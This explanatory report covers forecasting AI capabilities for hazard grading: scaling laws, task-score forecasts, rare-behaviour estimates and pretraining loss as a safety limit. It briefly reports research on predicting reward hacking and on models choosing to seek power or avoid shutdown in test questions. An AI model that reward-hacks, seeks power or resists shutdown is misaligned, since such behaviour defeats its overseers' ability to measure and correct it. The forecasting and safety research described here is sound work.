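An attack can also do harm without being completed, for example if it steals passwords before it is abandoned. A skilled person might take over where the model stalls, so a model that can do most of the steps would already be a considerable help. For that kind of misuse, partial progress may track the danger better than the completion rate does, and the danger would rise more smoothly.

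Smooth progress on individual steps can therefore support a grade, but only if the grader knows how many steps the harmful task has, how accurately a model must perform them and which are hardest. For The Last Ones, most of this is known because experts designed the attack chain. Other dangers are harder to divide into steps. CSET describes an experiment by RAND, a research organisation, in which groups spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with help from a language model. The models of the time did not seem to help. Forecasting when a later model would help requires a continuous measure of progress towards a useful plan, which CSET thinks would not be straightforward to develop.

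## How well task performance has been forecast from smaller models

While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of how well it would write computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method and compares the forecast with the result. The engineers began with the model's final loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They fitted the formula

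L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, C. Here c is the floor on the loss, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c. They made this prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

For coding they used HumanEval, a set of short problems in the programming language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the proportion of its attempts that work. Across small models, the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed

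−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E means the average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 1. The engineers estimated the constants from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They recorded their predictions before training ended, using only information they'd had before it started.

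OpenAI had sorted most of the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot, and almost as accurate for the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This forecast shows that some capabilities can be predicted, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and zero has no logarithm, so a small model's result is usable if it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts but not if it never does. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given many attempts. A grader worries most about abilities that small models don't show at all, and those are more like the 15 problems that OpenAI excluded.

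OpenAI also reported a test on which extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong forecast. Performance on Hindsight Neglect, which checks whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, had worsened as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company said it would register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that others would do the same.

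### Two ways to forecast a score

Many forecasters go through loss, in two stages:

1. Train a series of small models with the same recipe, and record the compute, loss and test score of each.
2. Fit a scaling law that gives loss from compute.
3. Fit a second curve that gives the score from loss.
4. Put the planned run's compute into the scaling law, and put the resulting loss into the second curve.

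The second curve is usually an S-shaped logistic function,

Q = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

where Q is the score, b the score from guessing, a the height of the climb and L₀ the loss at its midpoint. The constant k sets the steepness, and is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. Suppose guessing scores 25 per cent, a perfect model scores 100, and k is −20. At the curve's midpoint, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 7.5 percentage points.

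Errors of this size are realistic. Delphi is a series of open models built to test such forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) counts 81 small runs and 7 larger ones that the forecasters set aside to check their predictions. *About Delphi*, by Marin, the project behind the models, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion weights. The forecasters used 300 times less compute than the run itself. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for all seven larger runs on a broad mixture of text and puts the Delphi team's average error at 0.018. A standard scaling law fitted to the small runs missed by 0.149, so an inexperienced forecaster could have done far worse.

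The other method predicts the score from compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple proposed the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). A and α are constants for a particular test. It closely resembles OpenAI's formula, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

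If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, which is the same as replacing Q with its square root. A score of 0.16 per cent becomes 4 per cent, then 20, 45 and 67. A single smooth formula produces all these increases, though on a small test the early ones would be invisible and the next ones would look abrupt.

### Forecasts from compute

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion weights, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, including science questions, maths word problems and programming. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

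The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points for SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points for GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the forecaster converts loss into a score.

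They also extended the formula to cases where a model gets several attempts at a programming problem and needs only one to work. These cases matter to a grader because an attacker can often try again. More compute and more attempts both raise the success rate, and extra attempts help more when the model has had more training. On HumanEval, the extended formula missed by 2.8 points when they extrapolated to more compute and more than 32 attempts.

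These are good results, but the extrapolation of 6.7 times is much shorter than OpenAI's. To get a stable fit, the researchers also discarded any run that scored less than five points above guessing, so the method can't be used until an ability is already visible. They suggest that forecasters state how much compute it takes for scores on a test to become predictable.

The training data also affects the scores. When the researchers trained a second set of models on web text alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A grader who knew only the amount of compute could therefore be badly wrong about a run with an unusual mixture of data. All these models had only been pretrained, and the researchers note that later training stages can change the scores and might need a different formula.

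### Estimating the upper edge

A grader cares more about the best model somebody could make with a given amount of compute than about the average one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate that best performance in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. Many different groups had trained most of these models further after pretraining, so the results include the gains that forecasts from pretraining miss.

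For each of six benchmarks, they looked for the score that 98 per cent of models at a given level of pretraining compute would fail to exceed. They modelled this boundary as an S-shaped curve,

q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor and H the height of the climb. To push the curve to the upper edge, the fitting procedure penalises a model that scores above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one that scores the same distance below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary was 54 per cent on a set of hard maths problems and 42 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

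Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a boundary fitted to one period's models would hold for the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the proportion of new models under the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This is impressive for a formula that uses only compute, but a two-point shortfall would still put 4 per cent of models above the boundary, twice the intended share. The researchers also tested only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, and a frontier run by definition lies beyond that range.

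The boundary for mathematics kept rising. In a related analysis, the researchers estimated how the upper boundary changed over time for models with 13 billion weights. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, it rose from 3 to 94 per cent on the hard maths problems, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Better methods may not account for the whole rise, because later models of the same size may have trained on more text. Even so, anyone who had used the early maths boundary as a safety limit for models of that size would have underestimated the later one by 91 points.

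Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary again, and that the true boundary may already be higher than they estimate if their data includes too few models of some strong type. A leading developer is especially likely to have a new kind of recipe. The estimated boundary is also designed to leave 2 per cent of models above it, and those are the most important models to identify when grading hazards.

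### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Some researchers doubt that most tasks are predictable in the first place. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They plotted each task's score against loss and checked whether it followed

Q = a·e^(cL) + b

which becomes a straight line if one plots Q against e^(cL). They sorted the tasks into six classes by the shape of the results, without stating a numerical cut-off. Eighteen tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed in an S-shape.

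The 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks in one collection that fit one kind of formula in one set of models. Tasks with an S-shaped climb count as unpredictable here, although a logistic curve or Krajewski and colleagues' formula might fit some of them. It is unclear whether anyone could have fitted such a curve before the climb began. The classes also have different implications for safety. A task on which larger models do worse than expected leads to an overcautious grade, while one on which performance stays flat and then climbs leads to a grade that is too low.

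Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in the set-up could alter the shape of the curve. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, produced a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. The two groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues excluded another test because one group's testing software had contained wrong answers.

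Even the choice of text for measuring loss can matter. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the text collection RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. A forecaster who compares two planned runs by their loss could therefore misjudge which will be more capable.

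Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They explain it by tracing how a mark is calculated from a model's probabilities. The tester discards every possible continuation except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and gives a mark if the correct option has the highest probability.

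Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong options 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Its answer is scored as correct because the correct option has the highest probability. A larger model doubles the correct option's probability to 0.20 but gives one wrong option 0.25, so its answer is scored as wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

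The researchers tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks and measured how closely performance on each question tracked compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent once they took the wrong options into account, and fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong. Using the Brier score instead helped little. These results weaken the hope, from Schaeffer's earlier work on emergence, that continuous measures would make capabilities predictable.

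These correlations are for single questions, and averages over many questions can be much smoother, as Krajewski and colleagues' results show. The mechanism also requires a short list of wrong answers, so it would affect a multiple-choice test of knowledge about pathogens, but not a simulated cyberattack, in which the model has to produce its own commands.

### Forecasting from models that score near zero

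Some of the irregularity may come from training small models with poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each update moves the weights. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated a scaling law for loss from models with 4 million to 34 million weights, and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations, a law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

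Small models need this tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 per cent of the combinations of settings came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. A grader should therefore be suspicious of a failed forecast if the small models had little tuning. Even with better tuning, small errors grew when the researchers extrapolated. They claim that models with the same loss and the same training data tend to have the same abilities, but not that they can predict individual abilities.

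Forecasting is harder when every small model scores close to zero on a test, as happened with OpenAI's 15 excluded problems. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues first tried the two-stage method in this situation, using Delphi models to forecast scores on GSM8K. When they fitted both stages to the small models, the method predicted scores of roughly zero for the largest, and missed by 16 to 24 points. The loss was still changing, but the data didn't show what loss a model would need to start solving problems.

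One solution is to estimate the link between loss and score from other developers' models that can already do the task. This helped, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the predicted score. The researchers point out that the method is also no use at the frontier, because no outside model is more capable than the planned one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose giving the small models help. Their simplest method shows the model part of a correct solution, either the beginning or the whole text with some words hidden. They vary the amount of help, H, from none to all of the solution, and fit the score to compute and help together:

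Q = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

F is a floor for models that can't yet do the task, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve, and C is now the logarithm of compute. Help and compute are interchangeable in this formula. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, adding half a unit of help would shift the curve as far as multiplying compute by ten. After fitting the formula, the forecaster sets H to zero and reads off the score a larger model should get without help.

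Across maths tests and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of about 100 per cent for the largest, which scored 12 per cent. The forecast with hints missed by 3 points. For Delphi, the researchers used a variant in which a stronger model influences the choice of each token. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary curve's forecast was 13 points too low.

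This is the best evidence that task performance can be forecast even when it stays flat across small models, though doing so takes more work. The average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with only one random seed at most model sizes, compared with 3.3 after the researchers trained extra copies. This fits the evidence that luck matters in small runs. All the large models already existed, so these were not forecasts of unknown results.

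The method also needs a correct solution to every problem. For a simulated cyberattack, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model continue. They put the cost of one attempt at AISI's simulated attacks at $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. At those prices, ten attempts at each of 11 levels of help would cost at least $330,000, though small models would be cheaper to run. For a biological weapon, somebody would have to write out the dangerous procedure in full, which would itself be hazardous. The researchers give dangerous capabilities as a reason for their work but did not test any.

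Other forecasts are made after the run has started. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a model's scores will change during the rest of its training. Its inputs are the scores from the first 20 per cent of the run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 pieces of text. Averaging these probabilities into one loss figure would hide which kinds of text the model had improved on.

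On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss. The network learned from models with 90 million to 1 billion weights, yet it also worked on some with up to 12 billion and on one with a different architecture. The 80 per cent range it gives with each forecast contained the true score 77.6 per cent of the time. But a developer must complete a fifth of the run before using the network, so it can't be used to grade a run before it starts.

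Researchers have also tried to forecast abilities from changes inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in RL without doing the task properly. Using measurements from training, the predictor ranks a case where reward hacking later appears above one where it doesn't about 82 per cent of the time. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful advance forecasts for abilities with a known precursor, such as the attention patterns that let a model continue a repeated sequence. It says that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, so the approach is not yet established for frontier models.

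### Rare behaviours

Another kind of forecast concerns a model that already exists. Before release, a developer might test it on a few thousand harmful requests, while the public will send it billions of messages a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, presents a method for estimating what behaviors will appear at that larger scale.

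They begin with the probability that a particular request will produce the harmful behaviour if somebody sends it repeatedly. A request that fails every time in an ordinary test may still have a probability of one in a million. The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate this probability, p, for each request in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
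4. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the worst in 100,000.

If pₙ is the probability for the worst request in n, the straight line is equivalent to

−log pₙ = K / n^s

where K and s are constants. This has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' law, with the number of requests in place of compute. Suppose the worst request in 100 works once in 1,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 100. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again at each further step, the worst request in 10,000 will work about 5 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13 per cent.

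Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models and their pretrained versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000. Their method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

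Those underestimates are a problem for anyone who wants a safe limit. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The researchers mostly measured the probability of specific text or keywords, not whether a person could have used the answer. They also assumed that real users would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, but a determined attacker would adapt.

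The same method can forecast misaligned choices. Anthropic's research summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that the method predicted the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods, on multiple-choice questions that offered a model the chance to seek power or avoid being shut down. The method doesn't extrapolate to a larger model, so it can't grade a run in advance. It could make tests of a checkpoint more informative, because a developer would learn something even from requests that had not yet elicited the behavior being tested.

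### What a grader would need from a forecast

A forecast used to grade hazards should give an upper limit on performance that the finished model is unlikely to exceed. Most studies instead report the average error of a best guess. They vary in how far they extrapolate and in whether anyone knew the result when the forecast was made.

| Forecast | Extrapolation | Size of error | Recorded before the run ended |
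|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's coding, by OpenAI | At least 1,000 times the compute | Small, but no figure given | Yes |
| Delphi's final loss, by Marin | 300 times the compute | 0.2 per cent of the loss | Yes |
| 12 benchmarks, by Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average | No |
| Delphi's GSM8K score with hints, by van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 times the compute | Within 3 points | No |
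| 66 tasks, by Hu and colleagues | From the first fifth of a run | 2.0 points on average | No |

A grader can turn an average error into a limit by adding a margin, but the size of the margin depends on the task. If the errors in Krajewski and colleagues' study followed a bell curve, a grader facing an average error of 2.0 points would need a margin of about 6 points to be safe 99 per cent of the time. On GSM8K the average error was 5.6 points, so the same margin would often be too small. A grader can't know beforehand whether the errors on a dangerous task will resemble those on the school science questions or those on GSM8K.

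An error of two percentage points can also matter a great deal in a long task. In AISI's 32-step attack, for example, two points more accuracy per step could double the completion rate. For such a task, a forecaster would need smaller errors than these studies achieved on ordinary benchmarks, or would have to set an upper limit well above the best guess.

The evidence is thinnest for the abilities that matter most. Most of the tests are exams, common-sense questions, school mathematics and short programs. Jones and colleagues tested dangerous requests, but they forecast the behaviour of models that had already been trained. GPT-4 is the only model in the table that was at the frontier when its developer recorded a forecast, and the task was ordinary programming. Developers may have made other forecasts privately, but outsiders can't check those or learn how often they failed.

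Even an accurate forecast of a dangerous test score would leave open how much the model helps a person to do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this without a new trial for every model. Researchers would first measure how much several existing models help people with a harmful task, compared with working unaided. They would then fit

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the extra help, each B is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is the weight that the benchmark deserves. The weights for biology could differ from those for hacking. For a new model, researchers would need only the benchmark scores, and would run another human trial as a spot check or if the predicted help passed a set limit.

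A grader could in principle put forecast scores into this formula before a run. But the proposal is meant for minor updates to finished models, and the paper presents it as an initial step. The weights would have to come from trials with models less capable than the one being graded, and such trials can take months. If people benefit only once a model can complete some difficult step, trials with weaker models would show little of this benefit, and a straight-line formula would predict too little harm.

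## Pretraining loss as a basis for the grade

Forecasters have predicted pretraining loss more accurately than any ability, so a developer might do better to grade a run by its predicted loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep such figures secret because competitors can use them to judge a company's progress.

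Pachocki argues that most of the techniques developers use harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since anyone who can guess most of a text needs to store only the parts they would guess wrong. If this process supplies most of the intelligence, the predictor's error should track what models can do.

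Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that laboratories could adopt the proposal individually. Each would accept "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

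Such a limit serves as a hazard grade, although it isn't tied to a specific hazard. If the limit were 0.70, for example, a laboratory would have to improve its monitoring before training a model to a lower loss, whatever that model might be able to do.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, much as it had when forecasting GPT-4's loss. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how that model was made, OpenAI staff say the internal codebase is still their best test of this sort. The code isn't public, so a model can't score well by having memorised it.

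A model with loss L assigns the correct token a typical probability of e^(−L) (strictly, a geometric mean). The table converts to probabilities the losses from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Loss | Model or ability | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 37% |
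| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects but does not name | 50 to 51% |

Between the first ChatGPT and a model that could do new mathematics, the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct next token of code rose by ten percentage points. Nobody could predict the new ability from the size of that change. People can link loss to ability only by observing what models at each loss can do.

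机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss to other measures. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also give early warning of untested abilities. Developers can measure it before RL begins, which is when some of the risks may arise.

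Loss also seems to be a better guide than compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, and that a model's loss is therefore now a much better indicator of its ability than the total compute of its training run. This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss performed about equally well on tests, whatever their size.

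### The change of pace in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

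Suppose a developer has a model at 0.76 and wants to know when its models will reach 0.70, the upper end of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, closing the gap of 0.06 would take about 2.7 years. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, it would take under five months. A developer that had planned its precautions around the old rate would have over two years less than it expected.

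OpenAI may already be partway there. It also published the loss of an unreleased model, which METR left out of the fit. 机器之心 puts this model at 0.732 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, at 0.761. From 0.732, the remaining gap of 0.032 would take about two and a half months to close at the new rate.

The new rate is uncertain because it is based on a few models released within nine months. 机器之心 reports that METR gave a range of roughly 4 to 10 times the old rate. Since the old rate was 0.022 a year, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take between three and eight months.

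METR's lines describe a trend across models and don't forecast the result of any single run. The 13 models differ in size, data and design, and their dates are when OpenAI released them, which may be well after it trained them. To forecast a single run, a developer would need a scaling law like the ones for GPT-4 and Delphi. The trend is useful for estimating how soon a company will want to start a run that crosses a given limit.

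Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, though the change is smaller. By 机器之心's figures, they went from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then to 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. That is about 0.020 a year, followed by about 0.043. Some of this acceleration may come from comparing released models with one that Anthropic had not yet released. (Anthropic's numbers are lower than OpenAI's because it uses different text and units, so the levels can't be compared.)

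### What a given loss brings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post that collects reactions to the proposal, quotes him.

The published record mostly supports Yudkowsky. OpenAI did forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs, but it used compute rather than loss, and smaller models already had that skill. Researchers located thresholds in loss only after someone had trained models on both sides of them. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name an ability. "Transformative" could describe progress in biology, hacking or AI research, each of which calls for different filters and tests. The word is also so broad that almost any major advance would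 make the forecast come true.

The objection is strongest against a grade meant to name the dangerous capability. It is weaker against a limit that requires better monitoring whatever the capability is, provided that monitoring would catch the danger. But somebody still has to choose the limit. Without a forecast of what happens at 0.70, the case for stopping there rather than at 0.72 or 0.65 rests on a guess, or on the fact that no company has yet reached 0.70.

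The loss at which an ability first appears also depends partly on what developers know how to do after pretraining. The model that produced new mathematics at about 0.76 was presumably more than a pretrained predictor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. A model with the same loss but the later training of 2023 might have shown much less mathematical ability. The loss at which an ability first appears could therefore rise as developers' methods improve.

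### Gains that leave the loss unchanged

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, and says developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as the basis for a limit is that it leaves out RL. His main figures, which pair each model's loss with a capability score, appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), another Chinese news report, and in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

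The score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses the method of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, and adds results from internal benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
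| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier since the first such reasoning models, so this gap equals more than a year of progress at that rate. The public index gives similar values for the reasoning models, 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks is unlikely to have caused the gap.

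OpenAI improved the pretraining of GPT-4.5, which reached a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If laboratories had agreed in 2024 not to train models below a pretraining loss of 0.89, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A hazard grade needs the upper bound. If a developer knows that a planned run will reach a loss of 0.70, it can expect the model to be at least about as capable as others at that loss, but it can't rule out that RL will make the model much more capable.

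The gain in capability for a given fall in loss has also changed over time. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, it rose by about 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. 机器之心 reports that METR saw the same problem in its own analysis, because capability scores had accelerated far less in 2026 than the fall in loss had. Reaching a loss of 0.70 in five months instead of 2.7 years therefore doesn't mean that capability will advance by 2.7 years' worth in five months. Most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from something other than lower pretraining loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

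Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of these hidden gains for models that anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one. He then fitted a linear formula, which amounts to

S = a − bL + ct

where S is the model's score on Epoch AI's index, L the loss of its pretrained version, t its release date in years, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c gives the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52 per cent) would have continued at a fixed loss.

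On these figures, a limit on loss would at best halve the speed of progress, and any grade based on loss would go out of date. Next year, a model with a loss of 0.75 would be about 7 points more capable than the models on which this year's grade for that loss was based. Kaplan's examples suggest that this rise can be faster. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months, or nearly 16 points a year, although reasoning models first appeared during that period.

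Ivanov's formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, which suggests that loss and date together could support a useful forecast. But he fitted it to models whose scores he already knew. He also doubts that the result would hold for the leading companies, especially if a limit on loss meant they could improve their models only through RL and by using more computing power when the models run. Companies would then put more effort into both, and c might rise.

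### Comparing one model's loss with another's

Loss also depends on how the software divides text into tokens. If a model's negative log probabilities for a file add up to 225 and the software splits the file into 250 tokens, the loss is 225 / 250, or 0.90. If the software uses longer tokens and needs only 225 of them, the loss is 1.00, even though the model has predicted the file equally well. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, lists this among the main objections to the proposal, along with differences in vocabulary and in the text on which developers measure loss.

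OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If it doesn't, GPT-4o's loss would look too high and hide some progress, because the later tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and should usually produce fewer tokens. The old rate of 0.022 a year would then be too low, and METR's factor of seven for the acceleration would be too high. The estimate of five months would be affected less, because it uses only the rate since February 2026.

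Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes the tokenizer problem. In the example, this gives 0.25 both times. Ivanov normalised his losses so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer.

Choosing the text on which to measure loss is harder. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. He has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their general ability rose. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

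Ivanov's data count somewhat against Ord's objection. He measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his estimate hardly depended on which one he used. Results from individual datasets agreed less well. A broad mixture is therefore probably more reliable than a single source, especially because Lourie and colleagues found a case where changing the text reversed the order of two sets of models.

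Loss figures cannot yet be compared between companies. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale could not be applied to Anthropic, whose first Claude model was already at 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. A shared limit would require testing all models on the same text, which would have to be kept secret from every company that trains models, perhaps by having an outside body run the test. Mowshowitz thinks the figures are useful even without a shared test, because the relative progress of one company's models matters most at first.

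### Effects of turning loss into a limit

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse than it is. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. 机器之心 lists several ways he thinks it could happen:

- Developers usually make smaller and smaller updates to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change this schedule and leave the measured loss higher.
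- They could train the model on additional objectives besides predicting the next token.
- They could use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once and doesn't aim directly at next-token probabilities.
- They could let the format of the test text drift away from the format of the training data.

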